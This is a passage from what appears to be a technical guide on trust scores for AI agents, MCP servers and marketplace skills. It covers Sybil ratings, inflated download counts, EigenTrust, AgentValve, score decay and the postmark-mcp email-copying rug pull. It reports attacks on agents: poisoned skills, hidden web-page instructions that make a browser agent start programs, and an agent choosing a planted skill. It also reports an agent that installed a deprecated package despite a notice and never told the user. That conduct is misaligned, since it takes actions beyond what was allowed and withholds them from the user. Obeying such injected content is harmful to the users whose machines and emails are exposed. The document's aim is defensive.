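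No method of averaging can protect an agent's score from manipulation when it has only two ratings, so a designer also has to limit whose ratings count. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting only one rating per account prevents this, but the reviewer can open more accounts. Requiring proof of payment makes each fake rating more expensive, but an owner who pays their own agent from a second account gets the money back, minus fees.

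Mara's firm could also limit the total weight of strangers' ratings, so that fake ones mislead it mainly at the start. Suppose it counts all of these ratings together as at most ten calls in its Beta score. If all ten are fake and perfect, and the server then fails half of the firm's first 40 calls, the server's score is 0.60 when it should be 0.50. After 400 calls with the same failure rate, the score is 0.51.

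### Reviewers who share a funder

A new blockchain account needs coins to pay its fees, and the first ones usually come from another account. Xiong and colleagues traced these first coins and grouped reviewers whose coins led back to the same source. They then removed every rating by a reviewer in such a group.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers with a shared funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
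| Ratings by those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings before removal | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with any rating left | 1,312 (84.2%) | 954 (22.1%) | 3,770 (13.2%) |

If the groups are Sybil identities, most reputations on BSC and Base are not based on genuine reviews. But strangers can share a funder. Exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two people who bought coins from the same exchange can look like one party unless the analysis excludes those accounts. Tracing the money back several steps makes this error more likely, because many trails end at an exchange. Users may also share a funder because a platform paid their first fees. The study's abstract says the flagged reviewers acted in coordination, but its description of the method calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, which is safer.

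The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Independent customers are unlikely to behave this way. The 90.6% figure probably excludes this group because the main count ignores funding by smart contracts.

Common control doesn't show what the ratings were for, though. On BSC, 20 reviewers linked by one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of the blockchain's total. Most gave a score of 70, which is an odd score to give if the aim is to promote an agent. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 9.1 points on BSC but raised it by 11 on Ethereum. The BSC group could be an automated testing service, or somebody filling the registry with trial data.

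Whether raters are independent matters more to a trust score than their motives. If one operator runs 20 accounts, their ratings reflect one opinion, honest or not, and should count once. A shared funder is good enough evidence for capping a group's combined weight, provided the designer first excludes known exchanges and platforms from the list of funders, but accusing the group of fraud also requires evidence about its behaviour. The cap will miss attackers who fund each account from a different source.

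### ClawHub's download counts

Marketplaces often rank tools by downloads instead of ratings. A download shows only that a person or a program fetched the file. In early 2026, two separate demonstrations showed that download counts were easy to inflate on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot).

The first was by Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on the marketplace, which he compared to a mobile app store for agents when speaking to 404 Media (*Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*). The skill contained a backdoor he had designed to be harmless. The case study *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* records that he used a script to raise the download count. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*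 reports that the skill reached the top of the download chart and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

The skill's description now identifies it as a security demonstration and includes a warning not to trust popularity. ClawKit, a separate catalogue, has a copy titled *What Would Elon Do?* that shows this warning under the label "Official Verified".

*Hijacking trust* describes the second demonstration, by the security company Silverfort. ClawHub's normal download route limited the number of requests and counted the same user or address at most once an hour for each skill. But the developers had accidentally left open a second route to the counter that required no login and had no limits. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes had the top result in its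 category.

The skill reported the user's name and domain to Silverfort each time it ran. In six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. One person could run it many times, so far fewer people may have installed it. Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the planted skill, and its output gave the skill's top score as the reason. ClawHub calculated that score partly from downloads. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

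Silverfort did not publish an identical skill with an honest download count, so we cannot tell how many of the installations the false downloads caused. Controlled experiments on other software suggest that small increases in stars or download counts do little. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) added stars, which GitHub users give to show approval, to 100 of 622 new Python packages. The typical package in this group gained 20 or 69 stars, depending on the treatment. In a second experiment, they raised the median download count of some packages from about 20 to 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on later downloads.

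The findings are compatible, because Shen and colleagues kept their changes small enough that the packages did not enter GitHub's list of trending projects, whereas Silverfort's false downloads put its skill at the top of the search results. A false count probably does most harm when it determines what people and agents see first. Shen and colleagues warn that larger manipulations might work, and that coding agents may be more susceptible because people scrutinize the agents' choices less. A marketplace can reduce the danger by leaving download counts out of the score it gives to agents, even if it still shows the counts to people.

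Repairing the counter did not rid ClawHub of malicious skills. Security companies had already reported hundreds of them in February, after which ClawHub began to scan what people published. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and installed programs that steal data from Macs. Their publisher added them on 17 May, two months after the repair.
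- One contained 22 MB of padding, which made the file too large for some scanners to process.
- One gave financial advice and steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill.
- One got agents to pool cryptocurrency for a token launch from which its operator could profit at other buyers' expense.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't link any of them to false download counts. Even an accurate count would have been poor evidence about these skills, because every user whose agent installed one would have raised it.

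### EigenTrust

Mara's firm could ignore strangers and average only the ratings of firms it knows, which ERC-8004 already lets a caller do. But the firm may not know anyone who has used a particular agent. EigenTrust extends a short list of trusted raters to the parties they trust, then to the parties those trust, and so on. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, in which every participant can both supply files and rate other suppliers. It works as follows:

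1. Each party *i* subtracts its bad dealings with party *j* from its good ones. A negative result becomes zero.
2. Party *i* divides each result by the total of all its results, which gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that goes to *j*. The shares add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. Party *j*'s trust score is the sum of the shares it receives, each weighted by the giver's own trust score. The system repeats this calculation until the scores settle.
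4. In every round, a fixed fraction *a* of all trust goes to parties that the designers chose to trust in advance.

The formula for each round is

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ

where *t* is a trust score and *p*ⱼ is party *j*'s share of the advance trust.

Suppose there are three parties, A, B and C. The designers trust A in advance, and one fraudster runs B and C, which give all their trust to each other. A has had no good dealings with B or C, so EigenTrust assigns A's trust to the parties trusted in advance, which here means A itself. Each party starts with a score of one third.

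If *a* is zero, B and C pass their trust back and forth and keep two-thirds of the total forever. If *a* is 0.2, they keep 80% of their combined trust each round. After ten rounds they have 7% of the total, and eventually almost nothing.

Now suppose B does one good job for A. Because A has had no other good dealings, all its trust goes to B. The scores settle at 0.20 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.36 for C. With one honest job, the fraudster has gained 80% of all trust, nearly half of it through C, which has done no work for anyone. In a larger market, B's job might be one of A's 20 good dealings, and B would get a twentieth of A's trust.

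More fake accounts would not help the fraudster. If A gives the group a share *x* of its trust, nobody else outside trusts the group, and its members trust only one another, the group's total is

*x* × *t*_A × (1 − *a*) / *a*

The formula does not include the number of accounts, so adding accounts only divides the group's total into smaller parts. That total depends on how much trust honest parties give the group.

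Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust sharply reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of the participants worked together to defeat it. The method depends on the parties trusted in advance. If one of them belongs to the fraudster, the system feeds trust into the fraudster's group in every round. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few trusted parties, such as the network's designers.

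It is also hard to set a threshold for these scores, because they add up to 1 across the market. A score of 0.2 is low among three parties but very high among 10,000. A high rank doesn't show that a party is good in any absolute sense, and step 1 gives a party with a bad record the same zero as one that nobody has tried. Mara's host could use EigenTrust to choose between translation agents, but it would need other evidence to decide whether even the best one should see customers' debts.

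EigenTrust also assumes that a good supplier is an honest rater. A fraudster can exploit this by dividing the work, as B and C do in the example. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues observe that EigenTrust is very effective against three types of malicious coalition but performs poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious participant. The assumption fits agents that hire one another better than it fits MCP servers, which normally don't rate anyone.

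### AgentValve

EigenTrust limits a fake group's share of trust but doesn't quantify how much the group's victims could lose. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that measures trust in money. If a buyer pays an agent $10 and reports a good result, the system records $10 of trust from the buyer to that agent. A later payment goes through only if chains of these trust links from the payer to the recipient have enough unused trust to cover it.

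In an example from the paper, two honest agents each have a link worth 10 to a malicious agent, B. B creates four fake identities and records links of 1,000 among them. Any chain from an honest agent to the fake group must use one of the two honest links, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk in the whole group at any time. Adding more identities or internal links doesn't change this limit.

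To prevent several payments from using the same trust at once, AgentValve reserves it along the chain when a payment goes through. The buyer's report then determines what happens to it:

- After a good report, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer's direct link to the seller grows by the amount paid.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again and nothing else changes.
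- After a bad report, AgentValve deletes the reserved trust permanently.

If one of B's identities takes a payment of 12 and the buyer reports fraud, the group can expose honest agents to at most 8 more through the existing links.

A newcomer has no links, so it can buy its first one from a party that the system trusts in advance. The fee is nonrefundable and equals the trust the newcomer receives, so someone who wants to expose buyers to $100 of fraud this way must first pay $100. This meets the condition that manipulation should cost at least as much as it earns. But a seller can also gain trust from satisfied buyers, who pay the seller instead of charging it a fee.

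Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities. They compared it with two policies that set payment limits from everybody's feedback, one by counting positive reports and the other by adding up the reported payments. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities under both policies, but did not grow under AgentValve. The test confirms that the program works as designed, but it adds little to the proof, because the attackers could not create new links from honest agents. It did not measure how easily real fraudsters could persuade honest buyers to create such links.

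The limit also blocks many honest payments. The researchers built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments between them. With the most generous settings, AgentValve allowed only 50. Another 44 were impossible under any settings because the accounts had too little trust between them, and the system's limits on the length and number of chains blocked the other six. In artificial networks with more links, nearly all payments went through under generous settings. AgentValve therefore blocks honest payments most often in new markets, where accounts have few links and buyers most need protection from strangers.

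A malicious buyer can keep honest buyers from using trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass. Processing a common payment on Ethereum also costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is expensive for a service that charges a few cents.

The limit applies only to the money at risk at any one time, so total losses can exceed it. If a buyer does not notice a fraud before the deadline, AgentValve releases the trust and the seller can use it again. An email server that secretly copied messages could collect good reports for years, and each report would raise the amount that others could pay it. AgentValve would still cap the payments at risk, but it would not cap the harm from the copied messages because it does not put a price on them.

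## Keeping the score up to date

All the evidence behind a trust score is about the past. After Mara's firm scores its email server using its own calls, a scan and other firms' ratings, someone has to decide when to lower, recalculate or withdraw that score. The table lists the main ways a correct score becomes stale.

| Cause | Example | What the firm can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The code changes | The developer releases a new version | A new hash, if the code runs on the firm's own machine |
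| The owner or the hosting changes | A stranger registers the server's lapsed domain | New registration details, if somebody looks them up |
| A vulnerability becomes known | A researcher finds a flaw in code that is a year old | A security advisory, if anyone publishes one |
| The evidence grows old | The firm last used the server in March | The dates on the evidence |
| A cached copy outlives a withdrawal | The scorer withdraws a score, but the firm's gateway still has yesterday's copy | Nothing, unless the copy has an expiry date |

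A newly discovered vulnerability is easy to overlook because the tool has not changed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes four serious flaws in old example servers from Anthropic. The worst, in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, allows hidden instructions on a web page to make the agent start any program on the user's machine. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and will not fix it. A score based on a hash and a clean scan from 2025 is now too high, even though the hash still matches.

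### The postmark-mcp incident

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, reports that the publisher was a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had other legitimate projects on GitHub. He copied the code from Postmark's official server and published it on npm under the same name. Koi counts fifteen versions, 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, that worked as described, and developers recommended the package to their colleagues.

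Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the engineer's address. The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The assistants detected no problem because every message also reached its intended recipient.

The engineer released this version on 17 September 2025 (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*). Koi published its report on 25 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*), and the security company Snyk issued an advisory the next day (*Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16*, 2025). Koi claims that its software caught the change the moment it appeared, but the public had no warning for eight days. When Koi asked the engineer for an explanation, he did not answer and deleted the package from npm. This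 prevented new installations but left every installed copy running.

Nobody knows how much email he collected. Koi guesses that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts the downloads before removal at just over 1,643. If that is the package's lifetime total, it cannot have had 1,500 downloads a week for long. One user can also download a package many times, so 300 organizations is probably too high.

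The next table applies the common refresh rules to a firm that had a good score on record for version 1.0.15.

| Refresh rule | When it would have taken effect | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the score with each day since the last update | Never, because the release restarts the count | The score would have risen, unless a new scan found the line |
| Give recent calls more weight than old ones | Never, because every email arrived | No change |
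| Reset the score when the owner changes | Never, because the owner was the same | No change |
| Reset the score when the code's hash changes | When the host loaded version 1.0.16 | The host would have held the new version back for review |
| Scan again every day | Within a day, if the scanner recognized the line | Up to a day of copied email |
| Withdraw the score after a security advisory | 26 September | Nine days of copied email |
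| Let the score expire after 30 days | On the expiry date, perhaps weeks later | Days or weeks of copied email |

Only resetting the score when the hash changed could reliably have acted before the first email was copied. A changed hash does not show what is wrong with a release, but a reviewer who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have seen one new line containing a stranger's address. The same rule would also have triggered a review at every earlier harmless update, and people who have approved a dozen of those may not read the next one closely. If the engineer had run the tool as a remote server, the host would not have detected a new hash.

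Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who cite the incident as a precedent for the attacks they study, point out that a check before deployment can observe only the honest phase. Comparing a tool with an earlier version doesn't help if the tool was malicious from its first version, as 82% were in the OX Security data reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

### Decay by time

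The simplest refresh rule lowers the score a little every day. SkillFortify, the tool that scores skills on four signals, multiplies a skill's score by

e^(−0.01 × days since the last update)

A score halves about every 69 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.67 after 30 days and 0.37 after 90. Bhardwaj argues that a skill nobody maintains becomes riskier because its vulnerabilities go unpatched, its dependencies become outdated, and the agents that use it change. Bhardwaj also argues that the rate fits the observation that open-source packages are significantly more likely to contain unpatched vulnerabilities after three to six months without maintenance.

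Anthropic's archived servers illustrate the danger. If we count from May 2025, the formula would have cut their scores by more than 99% by November 2026, which seems about right for programs with serious flaws that nobody will fix.

But the score falls much faster than Bhardwaj's reason justifies. After three months, when the observed rise in risk is only beginning, a skill has lost 59% of its score. A skill that starts at 0.9 drops out of SkillFortify's "formally verified" level after 19 days and out of "community verified" after 59. After 129 days it falls to "unsigned", even though its signature is still valid.

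This penalizes tools that are finished. Mara's payment-reminder skill may be a page of sound advice on writing polite letters, which needs no monthly release. Bhardwaj suggests that a company could require at least the "community verified" level for skills in production. Under that policy, even a perfect skill fails after 70 days without a release, so its developer has to keep publishing new versions even when nothing needs changing. These needless releases take up reviewers' time and make a harmful release harder to notice.

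The formula also restores a skill's score at the moment when a rug pull arrives. At an update SkillFortify evaluates all four signals again, but a harmful release from an established publisher leaves three of them (provenance, community and history) as they were. Suppose a skill has no dependencies and perfect signals, and its last update was 60 days ago. Its score has decayed to 0.55. Then its publisher releases a malicious version:

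- If the code analysis misses the malicious part, the score jumps to 1.
- If the analysis finds a critical violation, the behaviour signal falls to 0. The new score is 0.7, which is still higher than the clean version had the day before.

The second result occurs whenever releases are at least 36 days apart, because by then decay has removed more than the 30% that the behaviour signal contributes. A designer can avoid both results by capping the new version's score at the old version's decayed score until there is fresh evidence about the new code.

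### Decay towards the prior

SkillFortify's decay ends at zero, the score of a proven offender. But a firm that has not used a server for a year has merely lost track of it. A Beta score can express this, because the scorer can shrink the evidence and leave the prior alone. Let *w* be a weight that starts at 1 and falls with age. With *g* good outcomes, *b* bad ones and a prior of Beta(α, β), the score is

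score = (α + *wg*) / (α + β + *w*(*g* + *b*))

As *w* approaches zero, the score returns to α/(α + β), which is where a newcomer starts.

Suppose the firm has made 48 good calls to the email server and no bad ones, and then stops using it. The table uses the flat Beta(1, 1) prior and SkillFortify's rate of 0.01 a day for both methods. The last column gives the success rate that the server has a 95% chance of exceeding when the score decays towards the prior.

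| Days without new evidence | Score with decay towards zero | Score with decay towards the prior | Lower end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 365 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

If the score is read as a forecast, 0.03 after a year means that nearly every call will fail, and the firm has no evidence for that. A score of 0.69, with 0.26 as the lower end of its range, describes what the firm knows more fairly. The firm would still be protected, because it uses the lower end for debt letters and 0.26 is far too low for those.

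SkillFortify also differs in counting days from the developer's last release. Here the firm counts from its own last observation of the tool, so a finished tool that is still used daily keeps its score.

Decay towards the prior has a serious flaw of its own, because bad evidence fades too. A server that has failed all 48 calls scores 0.02, but after a year without calls it scores 0.31. Its developer can raise a bad score by waiting, without paying for a new domain.

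It is better to let all outcomes age, with a rule that ageing may never raise a score, than to let only the good ones age. Under that rule, a server with 90 good calls and ten bad ones falls from 0.89 to 0.73 in a year, and the one with 48 failures stays at 0.02. Ageing only the good outcomes is too harsh on ordinary tools, and would lower the first server's score to 0.23.

Scorers should handle poor maintenance separately from both methods. If a developer has archived a project or left a known flaw open, the scorer can record that and cap the score immediately instead of waiting months for it to decay.

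### Forgetting factors

A scorer can also age evidence by the number of calls instead of the number of days, by applying a forgetting factor to all old evidence each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.95, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, the one before that 0.90, and so on. These weights add up to

1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

A record of any length therefore counts as about 20 outcomes. In the penalized Beta score, a long clean record can mask a recent violation, and the forgetting factor prevents this. With the same penalty of 20 and the forgetting factor added, one violation lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.49, whether the agent has 98 earlier clean outcomes or a million.

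The price is noise, because an average over few outcomes depends heavily on luck. Suppose a tool always succeeds on a share *p* of its calls and each failure counts once. With a forgetting factor φ, the variance of its weighted success rate settles at

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

More calls do not reduce this variance, although they keep reducing the variance of a plain Beta score. The table compares the benefit with the drawback. Its third column uses the penalty of 20 and starts from a long clean record. The last column gives the standard deviation of the unpenalized score for a tool that succeeds on 90% of its calls.

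| Forgetting factor | Total weight of the record | Violations in a row to fall below 0.3 | Random variation in an unchanged tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 12 | 0.02 |
| None, after 998 outcomes | 998 | 117 | 0.01 |

At 0.95, this tool's score averages 0.86 but falls below 0.8 about 8% of the time. A firm with a threshold of 0.8 would keep suspending the tool even though it hadn't changed. At 0.99, the score almost never falls below 0.8.

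A low factor also makes strict requirements impossible to meet. At 0.95, the total weight never exceeds 20, so the firm can't confirm a success rate above 87%, even for a flawless server. To reach the 58 good outcomes needed to confirm a rate of at least 95%, the firm would need a factor of at least 0.983.

The time that 20 outcomes cover depends on how often the tool is used. Mara's firm sends three reminders a week, so 20 outcomes cover almost seven weeks. For an agent that makes 1,000 calls an hour, they cover little more than a minute. After a violation with a penalty of 20, that agent's score would be back above 0.9 within 53 clean calls, or about three minutes. Forgetting old outcomes is reasonable for reliability, because an outage last month is weak evidence of how the tool will perform today. But a confirmed theft of email should not be forgotten this way, which is another reason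 to handle honesty with a veto outside the average.

### Refreshing after an event

Decay lowers every score, whether or not anything has happened to the tool. A scorer can instead recalculate a score when it learns of an event, such as a new hash, a new owner or a new advisory. This is quicker and causes fewer false alarms, but it works only if the event leaves a trace that the scorer looks for.

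Many companies watch for CVE numbers, the identifiers in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but not every known security problem has one. Snyk's advisory for postmark-mcp has no CVE number, and neither do the four flaws in Anthropic's archived servers. A scorer that watched only for CVE numbers would have kept its old scores for these servers.

The firm also has to know which tools it runs. According to Help Net Security, agents often start the archived servers through npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. Servers started this way never appear in a project's list of dependencies, so an advisory about them matches nothing in the firm's records.

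A change of owner can be just as quiet. OX Security looked up the addresses of 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 different hostnames. Its research lead describes the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). About 2.3% of the hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led anywhere. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would take over an established server's identity, along with the requests of every agent still set up to call it. (The article counts five registries as the source of the list, while Infosecurity Magazine names three, but they agree on the number of hostnames.)

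Six domains out of 5,095 is a very small share, and OX does not report that anyone has bought one to attack users. But all six would cost at most $72 a year, and if a trust score is tied to the address, whoever buys the domain also gets its score.

Two simple rules would prevent this. The scorer should suspend a score when the server's hostname stops working and treat the server as new if it comes back. It should also compare the domain's registration date with the date of the score. If the registration is later, the score describes a previous owner's server. This check does not catch a private sale, which usually leaves the registration date unchanged.

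A server's hosting can change while its owner stays the same. OX found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States and that 0.45% used services that expose a personal computer to the internet. It warns that an operator could launch a server at an American address and later send the traffic elsewhere. If Mara's firm approved the email server partly because of where it stores customers' data, someone has to recheck the location periodically.

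### How long a scheduled check takes

Some changes produce no event at all, such as new code on a remote server whose definitions stay the same. The scorer can find these only by checking on a schedule. Suppose it checks once every interval *I*, and each check has a chance *q* of catching a harmful change. The average delay works out as follows:

1. The change happens at a random moment between two checks, so the next check comes after *I*/2 on average.
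2. If each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, the scorer needs 1/*q* checks on average to catch the change.
3. The wait for the initial check is *I*/2, and each of the remaining 1/*q* − 1 checks adds a full interval.

Adding these together gives

mean delay = *I*/2 + *I*(1/*q* − 1) = *I*(1/*q* − 1/2)

The number of calls exposed to the harmful version is the delay in hours times the number of calls per hour. The table is based on an assumed ten calls an hour, day and night.

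| Chance that one check catches the change | Delay with daily checks | Calls exposed | Delay with hourly checks | Calls exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 120 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 0.5 | 36 hours | 360 | 1.5 hours | 15 |
| 0.25 | 84 hours | 840 | 3.5 hours | 35 |

The bottom row is based on checks that catch about the same share of rug pulls as MCPShield's probes did. Even at that rate, hourly checks leave only 35 calls exposed, but they may use more resources than the work they protect. MCPShield makes four test calls for each tool, so a server with ten tools would receive 960 test calls a day and only 240 real ones. Comparing hashes takes almost no resources. A scorer can therefore compare hashes every hour, or at every load, and run the probes only once a day or when a server has changed.

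Step 2 assumes that checks are independent, which is often wrong. A scanner that misses a line of code will miss it again on the next scan. In the 2025 test, mcp-scan detected four of the 120 malicious servers. If its checks were independent, *q* would be 1/30 and daily scans would find each malicious server in about a month on average. But it would probably keep missing the other 116 until somebody improved the scanner. The formula fits much better when the checks vary, such as when each one uses new probes or a different scanner. After a check misses something, running a different check is more useful than repeating the same one sooner.

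### Cached scores, expiry dates and revocation

Detecting a problem protects users only once the hosts that rely on the score receive the update. Most systems keep copies of scores to avoid looking them up before every call, so a score can stay in use after it is withdrawn. Suppose a marketplace fetches new scores every hour, a firm's gateway keeps its copy for 12 hours, and the host keeps its own for 24. A withdrawn score can then stay in use for up to 37 hours, or 18.5 on average, on top of the time it took to detect the problem. At ten calls an hour, up to 370 more calls would rely on the withdrawn score.

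The delays add up because each program counts the age of its copy from when it fetched it. If every score includes the time when the scorer calculated it, as AGTP-TRUST requires, the host can measure the age from then, and a 24-hour limit covers the whole chain from scorer to host. The time of calculation can still mislead, because a scorer can recalculate a score every night from a scan it ran last year, so the score also needs the date of its oldest important evidence.

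An expiry date works even if nobody notices a problem, but a bad score stays in use until that date. Revocation, in which the scorer publishes a list of withdrawn scores, can take effect within minutes, but only if hosts fetch the list. The two work best together. The designer must also decide what a host does when it cannot reach the scorer. If hosts still accept expired scores, an attacker can keep a withdrawn score in use by blocking the connection. If hosts reject them, a breakdown at the scorer stops every agent. Mara's host could keep reading invoices while the scorer is unreachable and hold outgoing email until it has a current score.

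Withdrawing a tool from a registry is a weak form of revocation. The copies of postmark-mcp that people had already installed went on copying email after the package disappeared from npm. Many packages cannot disappear at all. According to Help Net Security, npm does not let an owner remove a package that people downloaded 300 times or more in the last week, that has several owners, or that other public packages depend on. One of Anthropic's archived servers had 185,239 downloads in a week. (By that rule the engineer should not have been able to delete postmark-mcp if it really had 1,500 downloads a week, so npm may have helped him, or the download figure may be wrong.)

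An owner can instead mark a package as deprecated, which shows a warning but does not prevent installation. Glow Labs, the research team that found the flaws in the archived servers, counted more than 17.3 million downloads of deprecated MCP packages since July 2025. It also studied records of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such a package. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from its model's training data, where entries do not expire and nobody can delete them. The 98% figure does not show how often agents choose deprecated packages, because Glow Labs selected only sessions in which they had done so.

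Asking the agent to look up the package before installing it does not solve this. In one session the agent did so and received a deprecation notice, but it installed the package anyway and never told the user. The host therefore has to enforce a withdrawal with a block that the model cannot overrule. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, recommends that hosts refuse deprecated servers or at least warn the user, including about servers already installed. Cohen adds that this protects people only if every host does it. Model makers could also retrain their models to forget the old names, but Cohen thinks this is too expensive to be likely.

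Permissions can likewise stay in force after a withdrawal. In OX Security's test of Claude Code, the user's "always allow" for one harmless file also covered a later request for a file of passwords. OX ran the test with Haiku 3.5, an older model, and a newer one might have refused to hand over the file. But according to OX's summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic replied that a model's ability to spot malicious content is a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

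"Always allow" is in effect a cached decision that never expires. If Mara chooses it for the email server today and the scorer withdraws the server's score next month, the permission stays in force unless the host has tied it to the score. The host can do this by storing each permission with the hash and expiry date of the score it was based on, and asking Mara again when the hash no longer matches or the date has passed.

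## Tools and agents that behave well first and attack later

Suppose the scorer of Mara's email server has followed every rule for keeping a score current. It recalculated the score this morning from 998 clean calls, a matching hash and a scan that found nothing. But the server's developer has decided to start copying the firm's emails tomorrow. The score accurately reflects the server's record but does not reveal the developer's plan.

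The Beta score treats each call as a random draw with a fixed chance *p* of going well. This is reasonable for accidental faults, because a weak network connection drops messages at the same rate whether or not calls are scored. But a developer can work out what raises the score and behave well for that reason, in which case past conduct does not predict future conduct.

Reading the record more carefully does not solve this. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 scenarios in which the model repeatedly decides whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of them. But the prompts described how the partner's performance might change, which a developer planning to attack users later would not disclose.

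### The score as a budget

A tool or agent can build up its trust score by behaving normally and then abuse that trust. Each detected abuse lowers the score, but further normal outcomes raise it again. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper on trust among agents, calls one version of this an opportunistic-service attack, in which an agent gives good service when its reputation has fallen and bad service once its reputation has recovered.

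AgentCap's default rule makes the prices easy to calculate. An agent at 0.8 that commits one anomaly falls to 0.56, so its gap to 1 grows from 0.20 to 0.44. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap. After *n* normal outcomes the gap is 0.44 × 0.99^*n*, and the agent is back at 0.8 when

*n* = ln(0.20 / 0.44) / ln(0.99) ≈ 78.5

In an example banking policy from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, an agent may send money only with a score of at least 0.8, so one anomaly would suspend that right until the agent had 79 normal outcomes. To stay out of the sandbox, an agent needs only 21 normal outcomes for each anomaly. It can continue this pattern indefinitely, although its score would be too low for most sensitive work.

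Under the Beta score with a penalty of 20, offsetting a violation at this level takes almost the same number of good outcomes. At 0.8, the good total is four times the bad total, so a violation that adds 20 to the bad total takes 80 good outcomes to offset. The rules differ much more in how they treat a long record. The table assumes that the party starts with 998 clean outcomes and may act only while its score is at least 0.8. The last column shows how many good outcomes the party needs per violation once it has used up its initial advantage and attacks again whenever its score allows.

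| Rule | Score after one violation | Violations before it loses permission | Normal outcomes per later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, no penalty | 0.998 | 249 | 4 |
| Beta score, penalty of 20 | 0.98 | 13 | 80 |
| Beta score, penalty of 20, forgetting factor of 0.95 | 0.49 | 1 | 34 |
| AgentCap | 0.70 | 1 | 79 |

Without forgetting, a long clean record can offset many later violations. The 998 clean outcomes offset 13 violations in a row, and a million would offset about 12,500. A forgetting factor prevents this build-up, but it also makes bad outcomes fade, so offsetting each later violation takes only 34 normal outcomes instead of 80. AgentCap's rule prevents the build-up and still requires many normal outcomes to offset each violation.

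A party has to rebuild trust only after somebody detects a violation. A busy agent can also do this quickly, since 79 outcomes take less than five minutes at 1,000 calls an hour. A designer can require a minimum time as well as a number of outcomes before restoring a permission. Even then, the party may lose no money while rebuilding, since a server that charges for each call earns its usual fee on all 79.

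### Repeated small abuse and one large abuse

Any threshold allows some rate of abuse. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) proves for its own Beta-based scores that an agent's reputation settles at a fixed value if its mix of true and false reports stays the same. An agent can therefore choose a mix that keeps its score just above the threshold. Under the plain Beta score with a threshold of 0.8, it could cheat on nearly one call in five indefinitely.

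The other rules in the table limit repeated small abuse much better. If a server overcharges by $1 each time, and the firm detects every case, AgentCap's rule holds the long-run loss to $1 in 80 calls, or 1.25 cents a call. *ReDS* (2012), which adds reputation scores to a peer-to-peer lookup system, similarly concludes that attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour either lose chances to attack while they rebuild their scores, or keep low scores and lose chances all the time.

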